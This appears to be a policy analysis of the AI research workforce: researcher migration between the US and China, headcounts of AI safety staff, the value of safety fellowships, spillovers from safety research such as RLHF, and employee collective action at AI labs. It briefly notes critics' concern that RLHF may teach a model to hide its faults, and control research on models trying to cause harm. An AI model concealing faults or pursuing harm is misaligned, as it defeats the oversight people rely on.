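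In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had only been at Chinese institutions, which was nearly the same share as before. Eighty had some American affiliation, and most of them were now in China. This group of eighty was the most cited. American training may have made them better researchers, but American universities may also have chosen people who were already strong.

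Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave", but their data can't establish how common this is because they studied authors at a Chinese company. A Chinese student who finished a doctorate at Stanford and joined Google would not be in their sample. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better suited to measuring this because they chose people by where they worked in 2019, before anyone knew who would return.

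Some of the DeepSeek affiliations also look doubtful. The catalogue lists a children's hospital in Boston and a pharmaceutical company among the authors' current institutions. It may have confused people with the same name, in which case some of the recorded moves between China and America never happened. The finding that many authors never left China is probably more reliable, since such errors would tend to add foreign affiliations.

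### Visa changes

The United States has tightened its rules on foreign students and researchers. For years, it has restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's strategy of combining civilian and military technology. More recently, it has revoked student visas, and the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them generous grants. But it has also adopted rules that can stop citizens who violate export controls from leaving the country for months or years.

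American universities would find foreign students hard to replace. In 2024, nonresidents earned 67% of master's degrees and 55% of doctorates (about 3,300) in AI-software subjects, according to Stanford HAI. If a quarter fewer came and nobody took their places, the country would eventually produce about 800 fewer of these doctorates a year. Most of that loss would come in the 2030s, because doctorates take several years.

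No study cited here isolates the effect of the recent visa changes. Experts in IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* point out that many of the NeurIPS authors probably decided where to study or work several years earlier. China's share of NeurIPS authors had also more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, well before the latest restrictions. The steep fall in American net migration in 2025 fits the timing of the restrictions better, but weaker hiring or late profile updates could explain part of the fall.

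Opportunities in China have improved at the same time. Ma told an interviewer that pay there had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, and that researchers could now work for strong domestic companies. So some researchers who stayed in China might have done so even if American visas had been easy to get.

### National leads and world progress

Suppose n researchers move from country A to country B, and each produces a units of progress a year in A and b units in B. If discoveries stay in the country that makes them, then

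change in world progress = n × (b − a)

change in B's lead over A = n × (a + b).

Migration can transform the competition between two countries while barely changing the overall pace of AI. For example, two countries, A and B, might each have 1,000 researchers who each produce one unit of research a year. If 100 researchers move from A to B and stay equally productive, B goes from level with A to 200 units ahead, while world output stays at 2,000 units. If the move makes them 20% more productive, B leads by 220 units and world output rises by 1%.

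When researchers move from country A to country B, the move affects which country leads less if discoveries spread between them. If B published everything and A could use it immediately, B would gain no lead from the researchers' ideas, but A would still lose their skills as engineers and teachers.

Access to computing power is the clearest reason to expect researchers' productivity to differ between countries. Sheehan and Zhuang say that the United States has a major advantage over China in access to the best AI chips. If people and compute have equal weights in the formula for research effort used earlier, an extra researcher adds twice as much in a country with four times as much compute per researcher. The difference would be smaller for work that needs little compute. A shortage of chips may also push researchers towards methods that need less compute, which other countries can then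 copy.

American institutions produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions 30, by Stanford HAI's count, although China employed more of the NeurIPS authors. This supports the idea that researchers alone don't determine which country leads. But the count depends partly on judgements about which models matter, and many other differences between the countries could explain the gap.

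The best causal studies of migration, described earlier, mostly measured effects in the receiving country. The rise in American patenting after chemists arrived from Nazi Germany probably did increase the world's output, because the chemists could hardly have continued their work at home. A Chinese researcher today may be choosing between two well-equipped laboratories, so her move should make a much smaller difference to the world's output. American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians arrived, so counting only the newcomers' work would overstate the gain.

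A better test would compare similar AI researchers who ended up in different countries by chance. For instance, a study could follow AI researchers who won or lost a visa lottery and count what each group produced, wherever they lived. The losers' output would provide an estimate of what the winners would have produced had they not moved. None of the studies of AI migration discussed here makes this comparison, so the effect of location on AI researchers' productivity remains unknown.

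### Direction, openness and rivalry

Moving to another country can change what researchers work on, since national industries differ. In Stanford HAI's data, 20% of South Korea's AI researchers specialise in hardware and connected devices, which fits the country's large chip industry. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power. But most countries' AI patents cover similar technologies. India's and Australia's patent portfolios each overlap by almost 80% with those of both the US and China. Moving between large AI powers may therefore change a researcher's topic less than it changes who can use the results.

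Yang, for example, returned to China, where his company, Moonshot, lets others download and build on its Kimi models. Many American start-ups now do so. If he had joined OpenAI or Anthropic instead, he might have improved a stronger model, but outsiders could not have built on it so freely. Open release spreads progress, but it also makes misuse harder to control, because the developer can't take back a model that others have already downloaded.

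Ideas can cross borders in published papers, but practical skill often travels with people. An engineer may know how to rescue a failing training run without having written it down. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) describes visa limits, export controls and security reviews as obstacles to movement between the two countries. In it, an analyst named Li expects famous researchers and founders to keep crossing borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Li says tacit knowledge will stop moving as a result. If so, laboratories in each country will spend more time rediscovering what laboratories in the other already know.

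Migration of researchers could raise or lower the risks from AI. If it makes two countries equally advanced, companies in both may feel pressure to release models before testing them thoroughly. A country with a long lead could take more time for testing, but it might instead use the lead for military advantage. Researchers who have worked in both countries may also find it easier to share warnings about dangerous models, which is a reason to value migration even when it doesn't speed up AI progress.

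### For and against recruiting abroad

A country that recruits researchers from abroad gains skilled people whose schooling someone else paid for. Simon (2026) argues that decades of exchange with China have strengthened American research because the United States attracted many high-performing Chinese students and researchers. The Hoover Institution adds that visa restrictions could backfire by speeding up China's development of its own talent.

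The main objection is that the United States may be training its rival's best researchers. Ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 people returned to China. If none of them could have come to America and all had worked in China, China would have had all 100. By this rough test, admitting them helped China overall only if American experience made the ten who returned more than ten times as productive as they would otherwise have been.

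That assumes that everyone in the group was equally able. If the ten who returned would have produced half of the group's work anyway, American experience would only have had to more than double their output. They may also have passed on what they learned, especially the five who became professors. But some of the 100 would have gone to Europe or Canada if America had refused them, so China would not have gained them all. The American case for training graduates therefore depends heavily on retention, and it weakens as more of them return.

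Evidence about the average researcher is less reassuring about espionage, because one person with access to a company's most valuable secrets could do great harm. A government can respond by restricting access to particular projects rather than refusing visas to a whole nationality. Broad suspicion can make researchers feel unwelcome and give them a reason to take their skills elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed, and that in a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government.

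When researchers emigrate, the people who stay may also lose colleagues and teachers. In Zeki's data, India had a net loss of about 200 AI researchers in 2025, which was only 0.4% of its total, but the loss would be more serious if they were among the best. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might oppose migration because it makes researchers more productive. But visa restrictions would be an unreliable way to slow AI, since more than half of DeepSeek's researchers appear to have built their careers without leaving China.

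## How many people work on AI risks, and what does adding more achieve?

In 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations dedicated to AI safety and governance, and slightly more than half of them did technical research. Including academics and company staff who do similar work brings the total to several thousand. Adding people probably produces more safety research, but nobody knows how much more, because experienced supervisors are scarce and training programmes have not measured how many people they add to the field. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which may offset some of its benefit.

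### Counting the people

Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable or less dangerous. Governance work deals with the laws, standards and company policies that apply to them. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online summary of the field, gives about 400 full-time equivalents for both kinds of work in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. (Two half-time workers make one full-time equivalent.) The 2025 figure is the total staff of organisations known for work on AI safety. About 600 did technical research at some 70 organisations, and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy at another 45. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, enough to double every three to four years.

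The list behind these totals undercounts some groups and overcounts others. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical staff, but someone who works there counted about 18. It gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 governance staff, but a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks of very advanced AI. It also leaves out many Chinese research groups.

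Safety staff at companies are even harder to count. The list credits OpenAI with 15 technical safety researchers and 10 governance staff. A few months later, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that about 373 people focused on making AI safe at four AI companies, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired most of those 200 people in a few months, so the eightfold gap must come mainly from different definitions. For example, an engineer who builds a filter to stop a chatbot from giving out weapons recipes could be counted as either safety staff or a product engineer.

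Many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Of 954 safety papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had a clear link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. Safety organisations have about 600 technical staff, so if people outside them published at the same rate, there would be about 4,000 safety researchers in total. This figure is rough, because many of the others work on safety part-time and safety organisations publish much of their work as reports and blog posts. It fits an estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reported in *Safety Research & Resources*, that several thousand people work on major AI risks.

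### Safety's share of AI research

Counts of papers depend on definitions too. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on scientific research, found no accepted definition of AI safety, so it wrote a very broad one and trained a program to pick out matching articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of AI research. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, but the rest of AI research also grew. By comparison, medical uses of AI made up about 10% of AI research between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

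Safety's share of papers has since risen quickly at the main machine-learning conferences. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML in 2019, 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract. The 2023 figure is close to ETO's 2%, so growth since 2023 may explain much of the difference between 2% and 8.3%.

The table compares safety with the rest of AI on four of these measures. The last row uses the previous section's figure for the number of AI researchers and developers in the United States.

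| What is compared | Safety | Others for each one in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at three conferences, 2026 | 999 of 11,979 | about 11 |
| Staff of four AI companies, 2026 | 373 of about 11,000 | about 28 |
| AI papers in English, 2018–2023 | about 2% | about 49 |
| Technical staff of safety organisations worldwide, and AI researchers and developers in the US, 2025 | 620 and 220,520 | about 350 |

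All four ratios overstate the amount of capabilities research, because the "others" include people who study fairness, build hospital software or sell subscriptions. The company figures are the most relevant to frontier AI, and they can be partly corrected by removing sales staff. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles made up 31% of vacancies at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. If 30% of all staff at the four companies worked in sales, removing them would leave about 20 other employees for each one in safety. The real figure is probably between 20 and 28, since vacancies reflect planned hiring rather than current staff. Excluding lawyers, accountants and other staff who do no research would lower it further.

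A company's publications are a poor guide to how it uses its staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares the share of safety work in publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the margins of error overlap or nearly overlap. It also uses blog posts for two of the companies and an index of papers for the third. Companies gain little by publishing cheaper ways to train models, while publishing safety research can improve their reputation, so the safety share of publications probably exceeds the safety share of researchers' time.

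### What limits growth

The field has no shortage of applicants. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the full-time staff of all the organisations on the 2025 list, although some people complete more than one.

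Experienced supervisors seem to be much scarcer. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to guide junior ones. Organisations that cannot spare time for training hire only people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. MATS has an interest in the subject because it runs a training programme, but a finding that juniors are hard to place does not make the programme look better.

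A shortage of supervisors limits how fast a field can grow, because supervisors take years to train. Suppose each senior researcher can supervise two juniors at a time, training takes three years, and half of the juniors then become senior researchers. The number of seniors would then double every three years, which is growth of 26% a year. Doubling the number of applicants would not change that rate. Letting each senior supervise four juniors would speed up growth, but only if the juniors learned as much with half the attention.

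A shortage of grantmakers limits how much AI safety work gets funded. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to the field, but by one grantmaker's estimate only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide how to spend it, and they leave some promising projects unfunded for lack of time. Bureaucracy can also limit hiring. Some large organisations told MATS that they had room for more researchers but no permission to hire them.

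Some safety work also requires access that outsiders lack. Engineers at frontier companies have to build safety measures into products that millions of people use, and according to the same interviews, nobody can learn this work outside those companies. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) recommends subsidised access to frontier models for outside researchers. Without it, a new academic might have to test her ideas on weaker models, and the results might not carry over.

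### Do training programmes add people to the field?

Programmes report that many of their graduates go on to work in AI safety, but they do not compare these graduates with similar people who never took part. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes and found no published comparison group for any of them. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The table shows some of the figures she found.

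| Programme | Reported outcome | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security | Appears only in recruitment posts |
| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83) | Appears only in an appeal for donations |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | No definition of such roles and no number of graduates |

A low response rate can make such figures nearly useless. Thomas-Walters counts one MATS survey among the most transparent, but only 46% of alumni replied to it. If 80% of respondents to a survey like this worked in safety, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 37% (if no non-respondents did) to 91% (if all of them did).

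A later analysis of 123 MATS alumni is harder to interpret. The share working at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80% or more in its summary, but at least 83% for every cohort in its table. One cohort is listed as 94% at safety organisations and 100% at frontier companies, so the categories must overlap or contain mistakes. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Clay looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships on LinkedIn instead of surveying them, and found that they stayed in the field about as often as MATS alumni. He estimates that his sample covers a third to a half of all alumni, and people who list a fellowship on their profile may be more likely to have stayed.

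Even an accurate placement rate would not show how many people a programme adds. Suppose 100 graduates take safety jobs, but 60 of them would have found such jobs anyway. If employers could have filled 30 of the other 40 jobs with equally good people, the programme has added the equivalent of ten researchers. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people with that much commitment may well have entered the field by another route.

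In an earlier MATS alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But participants cannot observe what they would have done otherwise, and someone who enjoyed a fellowship may overrate its importance.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the acceptance score, as economists did with applicants for American health research grants. In its simplest form, the comparison is

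Y = a + τ × D + b × (score − cut-off) + error.

Y is the outcome, such as whether the person works on AI safety 18 months later, and D is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The coefficient b accounts for better applicants tending to do better anyway, and τ (tau) is the jump at the cut-off, which is the programme's effect on a borderline applicant. The design works best if small differences in score are only weakly related to ability, and in AI safety the relationship seems very weak. One senior researcher looked back at his ratings of 60 junior colleagues and found that he had initially rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average".

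The method would be difficult to apply to MATS. In the 2026 round, about 600 applicants passed a score cut-off, but mentors then chose whom to accept, and only about one in five could have received an offer. Comparing applicants on either side of that cut-off would measure the effect of being considered by mentors, which is much smaller than the effect of the fellowship. Most other programmes have too few places to produce a reliable result without combining their data. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants, but a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value.

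Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, replied to the audit that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner, even if they would have got there eventually. This is a reasonable aim if AI is advancing quickly, but it could also be measured by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first safety job. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had made detailed but unpublished assessments of MATS. Another programme, ML4Good, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment and said it would aim to include rejected applicants when assessing its next cohort.

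### Moving staff within companies

A company can increase its safety work much faster than a training programme can, by reassigning people it already employs. In 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That number equals 40% of the safety staff Olson counted across four companies.

It is unclear how much of this work reduces the risks that safety researchers study. Security work can stop thieves from copying a dangerous model, but reliability work may only keep the service from crashing. The engineers were also unlikely to become researchers quickly. But MATS found that companies rely heavily on their own engineers to turn safety research into working products, because these engineers already know the company's code. Reassigning engineers may therefore relieve a shortage that fellowships cannot.

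What a company loses by moving engineers to work on AI risks depends on what they would otherwise have done. Product engineers build features for customers, so moving them probably delays those features more than it slows research on stronger models. The company can also move them back as soon as a competitor releases something better.

### The case for adding people

The basic argument for moving people into safety research is that few people do it, so each extra person makes a large proportional difference. Suppose the four companies in Olson's count moved 100 suitable employees from other work to safety. Safety staff would rise by 27%, from 373 to 473, while the rest of the workforce would shrink by less than 1%. If we ignore compute and assume the parallelisation penalty λ is 0.5 for both kinds of work, safety research would speed up by about 13% and other work would slow down by about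 0.5%.

A small share does not prove a shortage, however, because one good test for a dangerous skill can serve ten companies, while each company needs its own team to build a model. Safety is also less neglected than it was a few years ago, having risen to 8.3% of conference papers. But some parts of the field still produce few conference papers. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted between 2019 and 2026, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only nine were about control, which means preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. (Control researchers may publish more elsewhere.) A new researcher's contribution may therefore depend more on which problem she chooses than on whether it is labeled "safety".

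The argument also assumes that more people produce more results. O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate technical areas of AI reliability and security by how much solving their problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. All but one rated at least one area highly on both. At $250,000 a year each, $10 million would pay for 20 researchers for those two years.

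These experts had reason to be optimistic, since O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had published in the areas concerned, and only about a tenth of those invited took part. Areas often received only three or four ratings each. The experts also judged eight important areas to be out of reach at that scale, including some of the work on securing AI systems and on understanding how models reason. Funding 20 people also helps only if someone can supervise them. Twenty juniors without guidance may take up so much of their senior colleagues' time that the group produces less than before.

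Research reduces risk only if developers use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which reviewers grade AI companies, gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A lack of published methods is unlikely to be their main problem, because their competitors use many of those methods and score better. Some companies do use this kind of research. OpenAI, for example, leads the index on risk assessment, partly because it runs a broad set of tests and works with outside testers.

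Safety measures are difficult to adopt even at a company that wants them. A measure that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it worse at coding or following instructions, and the company has to choose between a safer model and one that is more useful to its customers. Safety methods that also improve the product avoid this conflict and spread much more easily, but they are the most likely to speed up AI development.

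### When safety research makes AI more capable

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two answers from a language model. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down. It also turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

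Safety researchers still argue about whether RLHF was a good thing. A commenter on Thomas-Walters' audit cited "serious disagreement in the community" about it as a reason safety programmes are so hard to evaluate. Critics say that RLHF made chatbots profitable, which brought in investment and talent and left less time to solve harder problems. They also say it trains a model to give answers people like, so the model may learn to hide its faults rather than correct them.

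Defenders reply that companies would soon have found another way to make language models useful, because they had a strong commercial incentive. Training on examples of good answers, for instance, already worked fairly well. They also argue that researchers had to try the simple method before they could see where it fails and build something better. On this view, RLHF made chatbots arrive slightly sooner and gave safety researchers a realistic system to study.

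The dispute is partly about how much a delay would have been worth. If a safety method reduces the risk from advanced AI by s percentage points but brings that AI forward by t years, and other safety work would have reduced the risk by r points a year during that time, then

net reduction in risk = s − r × t.

Suppose a method removes 1 point of risk but brings advanced AI forward by six months, leaving less time for other work to reduce risk. If that other work reduces risk by 1 point a year, the method has a net gain of half a point. If it reduces risk by 3 points a year, the method has a net loss of half a point. Critics of RLHF tend to think it brought advanced AI forward a lot and reduced risk only a little, while defenders think the opposite. Nobody has measured either effect, and both depend on what companies would have done without RLHF.

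Capability gains can also be mistaken for safety progress. Many safety tests contain questions that more capable models answer better, such as questions about common misconceptions. Suppose safety scores have usually risen by 0.8 points for each point of general ability, and a new model gains 20 points of general ability and 18 points on the safety test. The usual pattern predicts a gain of 16, so at most 2 points come from anything specific to safety. A company that advertises all 18 points as safety progress is doing what critics call "safetywashing".

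Extra safety researchers add little by working on problems that shrink whenever models improve, such as mistakes a model makes because it lacks knowledge. Making fewer of these mistakes does make a model safer in that respect, but researchers can do more about problems that stay the same or grow as models become more capable, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

Training programmes can have spillovers too, because skills in safety research are useful for building AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, discusses the blurred line between safety research and building AI. A fellow who learns to run experiments on large models can join a frontier company's safety team and later move to the team that trains its next model. One reader of Clay's study asked how many alumni now do capabilities work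 at frontier companies, but the placement figures above don't measure this.

The risk of spillover varies a great deal between topics. About a fifth of the conference papers on safety concern training methods for alignment, which include RLHF, and an advance there can directly improve a product. Tests for dangerous capabilities, which are prominent among the areas rated highest by the experts in O'Brien and colleagues' study, do less to improve a model, though a developer could train on them. The top-ranked area is the study of how abilities emerge as models grow. This research could give warning of a dangerous ability before a model has it, but it could also help a company decide which larger model is worth building.

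## Can AI researchers change the course of AI by choosing where to work?

One researcher usually changes little by taking or refusing a job at an AI company, because someone else would do much of the same work. Founders, people with rare skills, and employees who act together can have a larger effect. But so far, employees have had more success deciding who runs an AI company than slowing its research.

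### What one job choice changes

The counterfactual effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens when a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. For the employer's output, it is

effect = a − p × b,

where a is the person's output, b is the output of the next candidate, and p is the chance that the employer would have hired that candidate instead of leaving the post empty. Suppose Ana would do one unit of research a year at an AI company and the next candidate, Ben, would do 0.9. If the company would certainly have hired Ben, Ana adds 0.1 units, or 10% of her output. If the post would have stayed empty, she adds all of it. If the two were equally likely, she adds 0.55 units.

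The effect on the whole field also depends on what Ben does next. Suppose he joins a second company in place of Carla, who would have produced 0.8 units. Carla then joins a third company in place of Dev, who would have produced 0.7, and Dev goes to work for a bank. Each company gains only 0.1 units, but the field gains 0.3, which is Ana's output minus Dev's. If the third company had hired both Carla and Dev, the field would have gained Ana's full unit.

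The effect also depends on what Ana would have done otherwise. If she would have done one unit of safety research at a nonprofit that cannot replace her, the nonprofit loses that unit while the company gains only 0.1 units.

Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that people who worry about AI should take alignment jobs, in which they would try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He writes that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried candidate refuses a post, someone just as good who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. On this view, a worried candidate who takes the job hardly changes how much work the team does, but may change which problems it works on.

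80,000 Hours' careers guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) is more sceptical that workers are easily replaced. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. The guide adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason to avoid harmful work even if someone else would do it.

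Both views may be right, depending on how hard the researcher is to replace. Safety research has many junior applicants but few experienced leads, so a new graduate who turns down a job may be replaced by someone 90% as productive, whereas a senior post might stay empty for a year.

### Joining a frontier developer

People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Safety researchers inside these companies can use stronger models and more compute than outsiders, and they can help write the rules for releasing new models. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the most valuable anywhere. It also says Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy" seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar safety policies.

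A few jobs offer unusual influence over the direction of AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help Anthropic design Claude's character. A small team that decides how a widely used model should behave can affect far more people than most research teams do, even if it doesn't change the pace of AI.

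People who learn skills at an AI company can also use them elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

The main objection is that most jobs at these companies speed up AI. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid work that mainly does this, including sales, fundraising and research on stronger models, unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal. In 2024 it judged that training larger models accelerated AI most and that work after pre-training accelerated it less. That judgment may be out of date, since capability gains increasingly come from post-training.

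One adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours thinks an additional researcher would speed up AI progress only negligibly. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more researcher would increase their number by only a six-thousandth. This comparison probably understates the effect of joining a frontier developer, where far fewer people train the leading models. For example, someone who joins a pre-training team of 50 expands it by 2%.

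Respected safety staff may also help a company recruit by making it look more responsible. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic mainly because of its safety reputation, but he worked on pre-training rather than safety. A safety team could therefore speed up AI development by attracting capabilities researchers, even if its own research did not.

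80,000 Hours warns that employees may also come to take the risks less seriously because of their colleagues, and recommends keeping friends outside the company. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Such agreements make it harder for outsiders to learn what insiders think.

Some critics find 80,000 Hours' advice too permissive. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that one extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds of aligning AI much smarter than humans, and that her contract may prevent her from sharing an important discovery with other companies. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.

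The charity's more recent material encourages staff at AI companies to put more pressure on their employers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin urges them to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He argues that companies respond partly because they fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talent.

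### Quitting or staying

In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a strategy he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters think worried employees should quit and worried companies should stop, whatever their rivals do. According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants a global pause but doubts it will happen, so he wants responsible companies to keep enough worried employees to make AI safe if the race continues.

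Zvi accepts the case for preparing for both outcomes, but he thinks resignations raise awareness and make a pause more likely. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) objects to the fallback plan itself. He argues that responsible companies that race ahead to gain time for safety work act much like any group that believes it should get powerful AI first because the group is good.

The disagreement depends heavily on how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe with a pause and a 70% chance without one. Suppose also that a wave of resignations raises the chance of a pause to 11% but weakens safety teams. The resignations do more harm than good if they lower the 70% chance by more than about 0.2 percentage points. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe without a pause were only 30%, they would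 have to lower it by more than about 0.7 points to do more harm than good.

In an exchange that Zvi quotes, Alexander gives a very good version of the fallback plan at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka replies that he finds it "extremely wild" to expect one group to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. People who share Habryka's pessimism have more reason to quit.

### Why groups have more power

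A company can replace one researcher much more easily than 50 who leave together. Suppose 100 of its researchers share a rare skill, and it can find ten equally good replacements every six months. If one researcher leaves, the company quickly fills her post. If 50 leave together, 40 posts are still empty six months later. But if the same 50 leave one at a time over three years, the company can replace them all.

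Acting together can also overcome competition between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this competition to a prisoner's dilemma. In this invented example, the numbers show how good each outcome is for companies A and B.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

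Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each. They would each get 3 if they both slowed down.

Suppose staff at both companies promise to strike if their own employer races. If a strike lowers a company's payoff by 3 points, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If it lowers the payoff by only 1.5 points, slowing down is better only when the rival slows down too, so each company still needs to trust the other.

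Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes agreements between unions at different AI companies. For example, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic could both refuse to build a "looped transformer", a design that would make models harder to monitor. Agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, though this one might be on the edge of what the law allows. Meta and DeepSeek could also still build the design.

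American law gives employees some protection when two or more act together, even without a union. A company cannot fire them for striking over working conditions, although it can replace them during the strike. A strike over human extinction would probably not be protected, but one over safety-team staffing or whistleblower protection might be. Astral Codex Ten argues that the law matters less than the scarcity of researchers, since a company would hesitate to fire dozens of people it cannot replace.

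### Google and military AI

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles against building AI for weapons. The petition probably contributed, but Google also faced embarrassing press coverage and had little revenue to lose because the contract was small. The Pentagon could use other contractors, so the petition changed Google's role more than the course of military AI.

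Google's retreat from military work did not last. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Google fired employees in 2024 who had protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2026 the company announced a classified contract with the Pentagon.

TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Companies therefore faced greater consequences for refusing than they had in 2018. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who helped organise protests and resigned in October 2026, concluded that petitions were not enough and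 that staff should have gone on strike.

### The OpenAI revolt of 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Most of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days, and a new board replaced most of the old one.

The threat was very effective because OpenAI would have had little value without its staff. But Microsoft was willing to hire them, an advantage most protesters lack, so they risked little by leaving. Employees with shares also had a financial reason to act, since they stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Investors and Altman pressured the board too.

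The revolt also shows that staff can use their power against oversight. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to ensure that AI benefited humanity, and 80,000 Hours argues that the board's defeat casts doubt on whether the company's structure would reliably put safety first. Employees who think their company is moving too slowly could use the same threat to speed it up.

### The founding of Anthropic

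Some OpenAI employees left and started a rival instead of issuing demands. Dario Amodei left in 2020 with a few colleagues and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. 80,000 Hours says seven people left to start the company, partly because of differences over safety. Founders can also want control over research or a larger share of the profits.

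Few job choices have changed AI as much as the decision to found Anthropic. If the company's policies did influence its competitors, a handful of founders changed safety practices across the industry. They also created another company that trains frontier models, which probably intensified the race. Alberto argues in *The Singularity Paradox* that this has happened repeatedly, with each new company founded to stop an existing one from winning.

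It is hard to say what would have happened if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI might have become more cautious, or the founders might have lost the same arguments for several more years. Some of the money that investors gave Anthropic would have gone to other AI companies, so the founders' effect on the pace of AI was smaller than Anthropic's total output would imply. Other companies might also have adopted safety policies without Anthropic's example, since governments were already taking more interest in AI risks by 2023.

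### *Pacing the Frontier* and a resignation

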